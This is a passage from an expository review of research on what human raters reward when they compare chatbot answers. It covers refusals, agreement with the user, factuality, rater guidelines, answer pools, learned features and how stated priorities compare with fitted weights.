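However, an answer that admits limits often also fails to help. For example, a model that replies that it has no opinions because it is an AI admits a limit but doesn't answer the question. Refusal is not one of the 29 properties, so this weight may include a dislike of refusals. Li and colleagues interpret the result as a strong desire to have every request addressed, even an unsafe one.

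Other studies find that people dislike refusals. Movva and colleagues report that users of the site tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. In the user study for *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance, which gives users some of what they asked for. Researchers would need counterfactual pairs to isolate the dislike of admitted limits.

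*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared people with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges on 27,734 pairs of answers. People, GPT-5.1 and Gemini favoured answers that took a personal stance without mentioning AI limitations, while Claude favoured the opposite. The study treated the stance and the missing disclaimer as one attribute, so it doesn't show which of these mattered.

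### Answers that agree with the user

In the 388 pairs where the user had expressed a subjective stance, support for that stance was the property people preferred most. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, but they also count a wish for vegan meals as a stance, and an itinerary with vegan restaurants is just a good answer to that request. The result is more worrying for questions that contained a mistake or bias, where people gave little weight to correcting the mistake, although it was GPT-4-Turbo's most preferred property.

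An earlier regression also found that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred.

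That 6-point figure is not comparable with the 13 points by which fewer severe errors raised the chance of winning in Chatbot Arena. Sharma and colleagues used a prior ten times narrower, which pulls weights more strongly towards zero for the same amount of data, and a more truthful answer may be only slightly more truthful. They also combined agreement with the user's stated beliefs and agreement with the user's implied beliefs into one feature, because the two overlapped too much for the regression to estimate each reliably.

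A separate experiment in the same paper helps explain why raters sometimes prefer false agreement. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two answers to a user who had stated one. One answer agreed convincingly, and the other explained why the user was wrong. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, which were those Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the false answer did not flatter them. When they chose it, they had most likely failed to recognize that it was false.

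An answer that agrees with the user can also be accurate, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated valid user claims from invalid ones in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Chatbot Arena, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims, where the more agreeable answer is often the more accurate one, but 23.4 points for invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In HH-RLHF, the gap for such invalid claims was 3.4 points. These figures don't control for length or other properties. They suggest that accuracy explains some, but not all, of the advantage of agreement in Chatbot Arena.

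### A factuality weight near zero

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) report the lowest weight on accuracy. Their dataset, *LFQA-HP-1M*, contains 1.3 million human choices between long answers, and they fitted a logistic regression with nine attributes to a sample of 5,074 pairs.

| Attribute | How it was scored | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Language model | 0.59 |
| Completeness | Language model | 0.41 |
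| Conciseness | Lexical density | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | Language model | 0.12 |
| Fluency | Language model | 0.09 |
| Factuality | Automated check of the answer's claims | 0.05 |
| Specificity | Trained classifier | 0.04 |
| Grammar | Grammar checker | −0.04 |
| Relevance | Language model | −0.31 |

Jahan and colleagues rescaled continuous scores such as factuality to run from 1 to 5. If the factuality weight of 0.052 applies to that scale, raising an answer from the lowest factuality score to the highest adds 4 × 0.052 = 0.21, which gives it a 55% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. One extra point of coherence gives it a 64% chance. The model predicted 68.3% of the test choices, nearly as many as GPT-4o (69.4%).

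Yet by the same reading, the weight of −0.31 for relevance would mean that people dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that relevance may hardly vary between the two answers, or that wordy answers score high on relevance but lose. Little variation would make the weight unreliable, but not necessarily negative. Another likely cause is overlap between the scores for relevance, coherence and completeness, which all came from the same language-model method. Whatever the cause, if we reject the relevance weight as a measure of what people want, we should be wary of reading the 0.05 weight for facts that way.

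The sample also contains few votes on chatbots, with only 750 pairs from Chatbot Arena. About 70% of it comes from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people vote on one another's posts. In the dataset, a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than another and still got a higher score.

### Votes on newer models

Li and colleagues' votes date from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-4-Turbo counted about three severe errors for every five answers. Current models make fewer severe errors, so the weights may have changed. Newer studies have collected many votes but rarely estimate a weight for errors. Wedgwood and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer because they expected correctness to be the main criterion for those questions. They may be right, but testing this requires an error weight.

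*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes in October 2026 on ten models that AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Scores on two mathematics competitions showed no clear relation to the models' ratings, and the model with the best score on one of them placed eighth. Voters may still have penalized wrong answers. Only about 12% of the questions were mathematical, and the eighth-placed model often spent so long on hidden reasoning that users got a short or forced answer. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings.

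Disagreement between voters and current models is also hard to interpret. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that three model judges all disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of 2,351 contests, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. The voters may have chosen the worse answer in these cases, or the models may share a bias, and the data don't show which. In a check of 100 votes for *Search Arena* (2025), three experts agreed with the users 68% of the time when ties were excluded, although only the user knows what the question was meant to achieve. Arena reported in autumn 2026 that models prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

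Arena has also developed a rating that combines votes with a separate measure of factuality. Each contest has two results, one from the human vote and one from the factuality of the two answers, and the method fits the ratings to both. A factuality weight controls how much the second result counts. This weight is a setting in the method, so it doesn't measure how much voters care about errors. Comparing the two results in each contest would show how often people vote for the less factual answer, but Arena would still have to ask them whether they had noticed the errors.

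## How guidelines, answer pools and platforms shape the weights

A company writes the raters' guidelines and chooses which answers they compare, and a website or contractor recruits the raters. Each of these choices can change an attribute weight, even if every rater perceives the answers correctly.

### What guidelines tell raters to reward

OpenAI published part of its guidelines for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked answers to prompts that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". A preference model fitted to the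 training rankings would probably give truthfulness a lower weight than one fitted to the evaluation rankings, even if the same people ranked the same answers. Treating that lower weight as a measure of how much truthfulness matters to OpenAI would be a mistake, and it might misrepresent the raters' priorities too.

The evaluation guide also has an exception under which raters should prefer an answer that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan application. Raters who followed this rule would give truthfulness more importance in some tasks than in others, and a single weight would average over the tasks.

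OpenAI chose its raters partly by how often they ranked answers the same way its researchers did, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. This could have built the researchers' preferences into the data. However, a second group from the same contractors, hired without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The screening evidently didn't make raters agree more with one another, although the two groups may still have had different preferences.

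A guideline can also define the attribute itself. In Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (2023), raters scored answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A correct answer had to be free of mistakes and cover everything the prompt asked for. An entirely true answer that skipped half the question would lose points for correctness, so a weight on this attribute reflects concern for completeness as well as factual accuracy.

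For a later version, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) asked raters to choose between two answers and explain why. The guidelines rank instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Several rules concern attributes that researchers often treat as signs of rater bias.

| Rule for raters | Weight it would affect |
|---|---|
| If the prompt requests no particular format, prefer better formatting | Formatting |
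| If the answers tie in all other respects, prefer the shorter one | Length |
| If nobody can answer the question definitively, prefer the answer that expresses uncertainty | Assertiveness |
| If the question rests on a false premise, prefer the answer that pushes back | Agreement with the user |

A positive weight on formatting in these data could come from raters who like headings or from raters who don't care about them but follow the rules. As with Dana and Karl, the votes alone can't separate the two.

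The written reasons help only a little. A language model classified 5.9% of them as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, 1.4% as mentioning agreement with the user or a matching style, and only 0.3% as mentioning how authoritative or assertive an answer was. Wang and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked. But Dana, who takes a firm tone as evidence of accuracy, would write that the answer was more accurate, and raters also know which reasons the guidelines approve of.

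*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to more than 40,000 pairs and revised the rules. Length should now normally not directly affect the ranking, except to break a tie in favour of the shorter answer. Still, 31.2% of the raters' written reasons contained words about length or detail, such as "concise" or "thorough". Some of these raters may have meant that an answer left out something important, which the rules allow them to penalise.

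Raters of programming answers received an extra instruction to check whether the code had enough explanatory comments. Words about length or detail appeared in 38.0% of their reasons, compared with 31.3% for general questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction. This is plausible, but the programming raters were also different people judging longer answers, and their reasons were about 8% longer, which gave them more chances to use such words. In science and mathematics, where raters had no such instruction, the figure was 33.5%.

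Clearer guidelines can also make raters agree more. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, after improvements that included explaining how the guidelines apply to unusual cases. The raters may have become better at recognising a helpful answer, or they may have learned to apply the same definition of helpfulness. Either would suit a company that wants consistent labels, but the second would make the weights look more reliable without making them more informative about what people value.

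### Patterns that raters pick up from instructions

Instructions can influence people in unintended ways. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing how well models understand language. Paid workers wrote the questions after reading instructions with a handful of examples. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a set of instructions shared one simple word pattern, and 60.5% of the questions in the finished dataset had the same pattern. In a dataset about time, every example on the duration of events contained "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions on that topic.

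When Parmar and colleagues collected questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the dominant patterns became much less common. The examples had therefore caused at least part of the repetition, even though "How long" is the natural way to ask about duration. Those workers were writing questions, however, and it is easier to copy a phrase than a standard of judgement. The priming that Hosking and colleagues observed in raters who had just looked for errors is closer to what might happen when people choose between answers.

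An example in the HelpSteer2 guidelines could teach raters to reward length. It shows two correct answers about photosynthesis, and the winner is much longer and has numbered steps and bullet points. The accompanying explanation praises the winner's style, formatting and additional facts. The written rule favours the shorter answer only when everything else is equal, so the example doesn't contradict it, but raters might remember the example better than the rule.

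Instructions sometimes tell raters to look for the same feature that a researcher might later discover in their ratings. Butenko (2025), in *An Annotator's Perspective*, describes a dataset built with Toloka, an AI training data company. Raters compared 1,242 pairs of answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Some found naturalness hard to judge because current models sound so human. During the project, Butenko's team therefore told raters to look out for "AI-sounding" phrases such as "Certainly! Here's…".

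If "Certainly!" had a large negative weight in the naturalness votes, that weight would partly reflect the rule, though many people probably do find the phrase artificial. A weight fitted to the votes on overall quality should be less affected, because the guidelines asked raters to judge each criterion separately and let them decide what mattered overall. The rule would probably still have some influence, since a rater who has just searched two answers for stock phrases is more likely to mark an answer down for using one. If the dataset recorded when the rule was introduced, comparing earlier and later votes would give a rough measure of its effect.

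### Changing the question or the rater

How raters are asked to judge answers matters even when the instructions are vague. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) deliberately left "quality" undefined and had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in two tasks. In one, the students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers and picked the better one or declared no preference. Each student judged the same pairs in both tasks, at different times and in a different order.

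A student's separate scores and direct choice gave the same result only 60% of the time. In 12% of cases the preference reversed, and in the other 28% one method showed a preference and the other didn't. Two students making the direct choice agreed 59% of the time and chose opposite answers 19% of the time. Changing the task affected the labels nearly as much as changing the person, although it produced fewer reversals.

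Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. But they did not repeat either task unchanged, so we don't know how often the students would have contradicted themselves anyway. If that figure were also about 40%, the format would have had no effect. However, only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one task also did so in the other, which suggests that the format did have an effect. The study also didn't fit attribute weights. Random changes of mind would shrink all the weights, while a format that made length easier to compare would change the weight on length in particular.

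Replacing the students with language models also changed the labels. The models' labels correlated only moderately with the students' choices of the better answer and agreed poorly with their ratings of how much better it was.

Contractors may also train raters in different habits. In HelpSteer3, raters supplied by Scale AI mostly called one answer clearly better, while those supplied by Translated, who judged answers in languages other than English, more often reported little or no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced more similar answers. Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2, who mostly reported small differences, though the guidelines on expressing preference strength also changed between the two datasets. The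 programming prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones, but raters reported strong preferences on them.

Researchers can also raise agreement by filtering votes after the raters have finished. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped pairs where even these differed widely or averaged out to a tie. Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878. The filtering removes careless votes, but it also removes pairs on which raters disagree because their tastes differ, so the weights reflect more agreement than there was among the raters.

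### What the answer pool allows a weight to measure

Anything that two answers have in common cancels out of the regression, so if every answer in a dataset is equally polite, the votes fit any weight on politeness equally well. A regression with a penalty on large weights will set that weight to zero, which readers could mistake for evidence that raters don't care about politeness.

Movva and colleagues call the attributes that differ between paired answers a dataset's measurable preferences, and those that predict the votes its expressed preferences. They illustrate the difference with PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose raters received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would discuss a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment had one model write four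 answers expressing diverse values, so they differed more in content, for instance in whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Even if the same people had rated both datasets, we could have learned little from PRISM about their taste for luxury.

An attribute's weight also depends on how much the attribute varies in the answer pool, because researchers usually express weights per standard deviation. Suppose each extra 100 words adds 0.1 to the sum inside the sigmoid. The standardised weight is then 0.1 in a pool where the difference in length has a standard deviation of 100 words, and 0.4 in a pool where the standard deviation is 400 words. A reader would think the second group of raters cared four times as much about length, although both groups respond to an extra 100 words in the same way.

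### Finding attributes with a sparse autoencoder

Movva and colleagues use a program to look for ways that answers differ, rather than listing attributes in advance. They convert each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using about four of them for any one pair.

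The result is readable because the autoencoder can use only four of its 32 features to describe how the two answers in a pair differ. Someone describing the differences between thousands of pairs of recipes under the same limit would do best with words such as "spicier" and "vegetarian", and the autoencoder learns its features in a similar way. The features are still only numbers, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then judges which answer fits the description better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.

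About 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed this test, but the average correlation was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough. On LMArena, for example, the feature described as refusing the user's request was active in 16% of pairs, while a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%, so the feature must also respond to something else.

Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the votes:

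P(A wins) = sigmoid( α + βz + γℓ )

Here z is the difference in the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The length term serves a similar purpose to the one in Arena's style control. Movva and colleagues fit this regression to one feature at a time, so it controls for length but not for the other features. For example, the effects of refusing and of formatting may overlap, because refusals rarely contain headings or lists. When the researchers put the ten strongest features of each of five datasets into a joint regression, 47 of the 50 still predicted the votes, which suggests that most do not simply duplicate one another.

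Each effect is the difference in win rate, in percentage points, between answers with more of the feature and answers with less. An effect of +19 means an answer with more of the feature beats a rival of the same length about 59.5% of the time and loses 40.5%. The table gives some of the results for the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
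| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
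| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Talks about being an AI | −20 |

The features match many of the reasons raters gave. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the four features active in the pair being compared, versus 33.3% for four features that were not active. But a rater who used a shortcut without noticing it would not mention it.

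The study provides little evidence about factuality because it excludes questions with objectively correct answers, partly to keep correctness from dominating the votes and partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture it. For example, "Exactly twelve minutes" and "Exactly eight minutes" have nearly the same embedding. The absence of factuality from the table is therefore not evidence that raters ignored it.

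### Who votes, and on what

Movva and colleagues compared five datasets directly by having a language model judge the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each. Several effects changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. Reddit users preferred answers that took a critical stance and stressed harmful consequences, unlike Community Alignment's raters, who disfavoured both features.

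These differences could arise even among people with the same values. Someone may enjoy a joke on a forum but find it irritating during a paid task about religion. The answers being compared also differ, since people wrote the Reddit comments and may be funnier than the models in HH-RLHF. The study can't separate the effects of the people judging, their purposes and the answers, because all three change between datasets.

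Developers often combine such datasets to train one model. If jokes have a weight of +0.3 in one dataset and −0.3 in another of the same size, the combined weight will be close to zero. A reader would conclude that people don't care about jokes, although both groups do.

The results on harmful requests show how strongly the setting can influence a weight. LMArena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, so votes on refusals come mostly from people who have just asked for something a model would refuse. The −31 reflects their reaction, with almost no influence from visitors who never make such requests. The InstructGPT contractors instead judged answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what the user wanted.

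In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers a reply's win rate by 14 points. But for the harm part of the dataset, Anthropic had workers pick the more harmful reply, then labeled the other one as preferred in the published data. The workers may well have disapproved of harmful replies, but this weight is negative because of how Anthropic set up the task and recorded the result.

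### Why mentioning sustainability lost votes

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than their rivals, one of the largest effects in the dataset. Indifference to the environment seemed a doubtful explanation because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so Movva and colleagues looked at the answers themselves.

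One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning answer suggested a black tuxedo, and the losing one said sustainability should come first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another user, a beginner, wanted help building a website, and the losing answer began with the environmental impact of web hosting. A person who cares deeply about the climate might reject both losing answers because they don't help. Movva and colleagues conclude that the weight mostly reflects irrelevance to the prompt.

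Other features of the same dataset support this explanation. Answers gained 36 points for being direct and practical, 20 for not emphasising community and 19 for not emphasising technology, and they lost 25 for offering cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details. Few people dislike community, technology, culture and the environment all at once. The model, which had to produce four answers with diverse values, more likely forced these themes into unrelated questions.

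The weight on sustainability may reflect raters' values as well as irrelevance, since it varied significantly with their politics and country. It also varied between individuals more than most weights did. Movva and colleagues fitted a model in which raters' individual weights follow a bell curve. For sustainability, the curve has a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22, which puts about 10% of raters above zero. One rater mentioned local and sustainable ingredients when explaining a choice of restaurant advice for Barcelona.

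Researchers could test the explanation by estimating the weight separately for questions where the environment matters, such as how to heat a house or which car to buy. If the weight were positive for those questions, the −34 would be a poor guide to what the raters value. A reward model trained on the existing votes might learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, even in answers to people who asked about it.

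### Raters who prefer paragraphs

The same method shows how an average can conceal a minority's preference. Using paragraphs instead of lists lowered the win rate by 48 points, the largest effect in Community Alignment. Individual raters also differed most on this feature, with weights that had a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs.

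They then gave each rater a personal weight on this one formatting feature, learned from up to 16 of the rater's conversations. This improved predictions of the rater's other votes by only about 1%, but a reader who preferred paragraphs might notice the difference in every answer. The researchers chose formatting because personalising it seems harmless, whereas a model that learned a user's political preferences could reinforce them.

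### Who decides which votes are mistaken

Movva and colleagues regard many of LMArena's votes against refusals as misaligned, and tested the effect of reversing them. They took up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and the loser, and trained a small reward model on the changed data. Its score on the safety part of the RewardBench 2 test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random choice would score 25%. Its scores in other areas, including mathematics and instruction following, hardly changed.

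Reversing the same kind of votes also changed the ranking of AI models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. Fairly few votes on one kind of request can therefore considerably affect which model appears best.

The experiment shows that the relabelling works if the aim is a model that refuses more of the requests RewardBench 2 treats as unsafe. It can't show that the voters were mistaken, because the researchers picked the feature and the direction of the change, and RewardBench 2 defines what counts as safe. The published requests range from sexual stories that many companies would prohibit to a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. People could reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse the interview.

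Someone who asked for the interview and voted for the answer that supplied it made no factual error, unlike the person who voted for "Exactly twelve minutes", and would have little reason to change the vote after learning more. A company may still have good reasons to overrule that person, especially when an answer could harm somebody else. It then applies a guideline after the vote instead of before it, much as OpenAI did when it told its evaluators to put harmlessness first.

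Anyone who fits weights to the relabelled data should therefore describe them as a mixture of the voters' preferences and the researchers' policy. Dropping the disputed pairs would avoid recording a preference for refusals that the voters never expressed, but it would also hide how much the voters disliked those refusals.

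## How the weights compare with what people say they want

A researcher can ask people what matters to them instead of inferring it from their votes. If their answers matched the fitted weights, that would be some evidence that the weights measure what people care about. Psychologists made this comparison decades before chatbots existed, using judgements such as whether a job candidate would succeed or whether it would rain.

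### Hidden qualities and visible cues

An employer can't see how well an applicant will do the job, and has to guess from cues such as exam results or a confident manner. The lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, describes both the hidden quality and the guess as weighted sums of the same cues:

true quality = e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + error

judgement = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a cue, e is how strongly the cue is associated with the quality being judged, and s is how much the judge relies on it. People judge well when their s weights resemble the e weights. A rater who treats length as a sign of accuracy will judge well when longer answers are more accurate, and badly when the extra length is padding.

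A fitted weight on length or formatting is an s weight. It can be large even if the rater cares only about accuracy, just as Dana's weight on assertiveness was.

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgement tasks. People's judgements correlated 0.55 with the truth on average. The weights people gave the cues matched the weights that best predicted the truth less closely when there were more than three cues (0.71, compared with 0.88 for two or three), and a chatbot's answer offers many more than three. People also seemed to use cues that the researchers had left out, especially when they had to find the cues themselves. Preference models can likewise miss raters' use of assertiveness when it isn't on the list of attributes.

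### How well people know their own weights

Policy capturing, or judgment analysis, estimates the s weights from a person's judgements. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe it as a way to find the consistent policy behind inconsistent judgements, and trace it to a 1955 paper by Kenneth Hammond. Researchers can also ask the person how much each cue mattered and compare these stated weights with the estimated ones. They call the degree of agreement self-insight.

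Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their judgements, and explain them with plausible theories about what should have mattered. A classic study of this kind of self-insight is Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, sum up the research by saying that self-insight is real but partial, and depends on how one measures it.

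People reported their weights more accurately in a more recent test. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), had each participant make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, then report the weight they had given each of nine attributes. The reported weights correlated with those fitted to the choices, on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw all the choices judged the weights less accurately than the participants did, so some of the participants' knowledge probably came from introspection.

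Morris and colleagues think studies from the 1970s and 1980s misjudged how well people understand their own choices because they assumed everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. Only 40% of their participants chose that way, and the rest used simpler rules. Attribute weights for chatbot answers usually depend on the same assumption.

Participants in these experiments could see each home's size and kitchen quality on the screen, but raters of chatbot answers have to infer accuracy. They may therefore know exactly how much they care about accuracy without knowing which features of the text made an answer seem accurate.

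### The PRISM survey and ratings

PRISM, one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed, includes both stated priorities and ratings from the same people. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants used a slider to show how strongly they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses".

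Most participants then held about six conversations with chatbots. In each, they wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the ratings can't reflect a company's rules the way HelpSteer2's might. They also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings.

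After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite first answer had done on the attributes from the survey, and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it. Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly with the priorities participants had stated in the survey.

### What the ratings rewarded

Chen and colleagues examined this gap further, using 29,347 first answers rated by 1,396 participants. They compared the answers each participant received to the same message, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. A program measured twelve features of the text, seven meant to correspond to attributes in the survey and five that the survey had not asked about.

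The table shows the average importance that participants stated, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the weight on each text feature. A weight is the change in rating points associated with a one standard deviation increase in the feature, with the other features held constant.

| Attribute in the survey | Stated importance | Text feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the user's message | 3.69 |
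| Factuality | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words ("informational density") | −0.51 |
| Fluency | 86.8 | Absence of cut-off endings, repetition and invented dialogue | 1.58 |
| Safety | 80.5 | Phrases expressing caution | 0.05 |
| Diversity of viewpoints | 76.0 | Phrases introducing other viewpoints | 0.65 |
| Creativity | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Reflecting the user's values | 54.2 | Similarity to the user's self-description | 0.83 |
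| Not asked | – | Length | 5.56 |
| Not asked | – | Lists, headings and bold type | 1.93 |
| Not asked | – | Positive sentiment | 0.19 |
| Not asked | – | Praise or validation of the user | 0.09 |
| Not asked | – | Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, even though the models had been told to be brief. The median answer had 57 words, so many answers exceeded the limit. When answers are this short, another 20 words may well add something useful, so the weight is weak evidence of whether people would prefer 800 words to 600.

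Informational density doesn't measure correctness, so an answer with three invented dates scores higher on it than an answer with one correct date. The −0.51 therefore shows only that participants did not reward answers for being full of numbers and names. Comparing the columns doesn't establish that people claim to value facts but don't reward them.

The two columns are also on different scales. Participants could rate every attribute at 90, because the survey didn't ask them to trade one off against another. As in other datasets, the weights depend partly on how much each feature varied among the answers.

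The twelve features leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared accounted for 19.5% of the variation among answers to the same message, and adding the twelve features raised this to 25.6%. Differences in accuracy, which nobody measured, may explain some of the rest.

Participants also preferred longer answers later in the conversations, when they rated two answers from the same model. The weight was smaller, at 1.84, but the tendency of better models to write longer answers can't explain it. In the first turn, length mattered more when the topic was controversial or the user's message was long, which suggests that people partly wanted an answer whose length suited the question.

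Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual. When their favourite answer was one standard deviation longer relative to its rivals, they rated its factuality about 0.09 standard deviations higher. The figure for informational density was only 0.01. They found answers with more lists and headings more helpful, and answers with refusal language less helpful.

We would expect this if people used length as a cue to factuality, but the survey's wording allows another explanation. The item combined "factual" with "informative", and longer answers often are more informative, so participants may have judged informativeness correctly without misjudging the facts.

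### Whether people reward what they say matters

Because the two scales are different, Chen and colleagues asked whether people who consider an attribute more important also reward it more. They let each person's weight depend on that person's stated priority:

weight of person i on attribute k = βₖ + γₖ × Sᵢₖ

Here β is the average weight, and S is how important the person rated the attribute relative to the other six, measured in standard deviations of that person's own ratings. A positive γ means people reward the attribute more when they give it higher priority.

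For helpfulness, γ was 0.69, the highest of the seven values. The average weight on similarity to the user's message was 3.69, so it would be about 4.4 for someone whose importance rating for helpfulness was one standard deviation above their own average. The result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing seven attributes, though it remained significant when the researchers used absolute instead of relative importance. The average γ was 0.09 with a standard error of 0.08, so it could easily be zero. People's stated priorities had little or no relation to how they rewarded these text features.

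The result was quite different when the researchers measured the attributes by other people's perceptions. They split the participants randomly into two halves. They used one half to calculate how factual, creative or safe people had found each chatbot's answers on average, after removing the part predictable from each rater's own priorities. They then tested whether people in the other half gave higher ratings to chatbots with high averages, which no participant saw, on the attributes those people had called important.

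The researchers also tried an intermediate measure that combined all twelve text features according to how well they predicted people's perceptions of each attribute. The table gives the average γ for all three measures.

| Measure of each attribute | Tested separately | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| The matching text feature | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| All twelve features combined | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions of the chatbot | 0.93 | 0.85 |

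The value of 0.85, with a standard error of 0.23, is clearly above zero. It also differs from the value for the text features by more than chance would explain, while the intermediate measure could not be reliably distinguished from either. People who said they cared about factuality tended to favour chatbots that others found factual.

At least some of the match between people's priorities and the chatbots they favoured concerned particular attributes. Chatbots that seemed good on one attribute usually seemed good on all of them, so the researchers tested whether the match reflected only general quality. When they paired each priority with the wrong attribute, for instance by testing whether people who valued safety favoured chatbots that seemed creative, the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06. With the original pairs, it stayed positive, at 0.29, after they removed each chatbot's general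 reputation from its scores.

The effect is small. A person who gives an attribute one standard deviation more priority rates a chatbot with a correspondingly stronger reputation for it less than one point higher, while the best and worst answers to a message typically differed by 52 points. The researchers decided to compare the three measures after writing their analysis plan, though the plan did include the test of the text features and a simpler version of the test with other people's perceptions.

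A group of raters like Dana could also give a chatbot a reputation for factuality that it doesn't deserve. Their ratings would then match their stated priorities, even though they were rewarding answers for seeming factual, whether or not they were.

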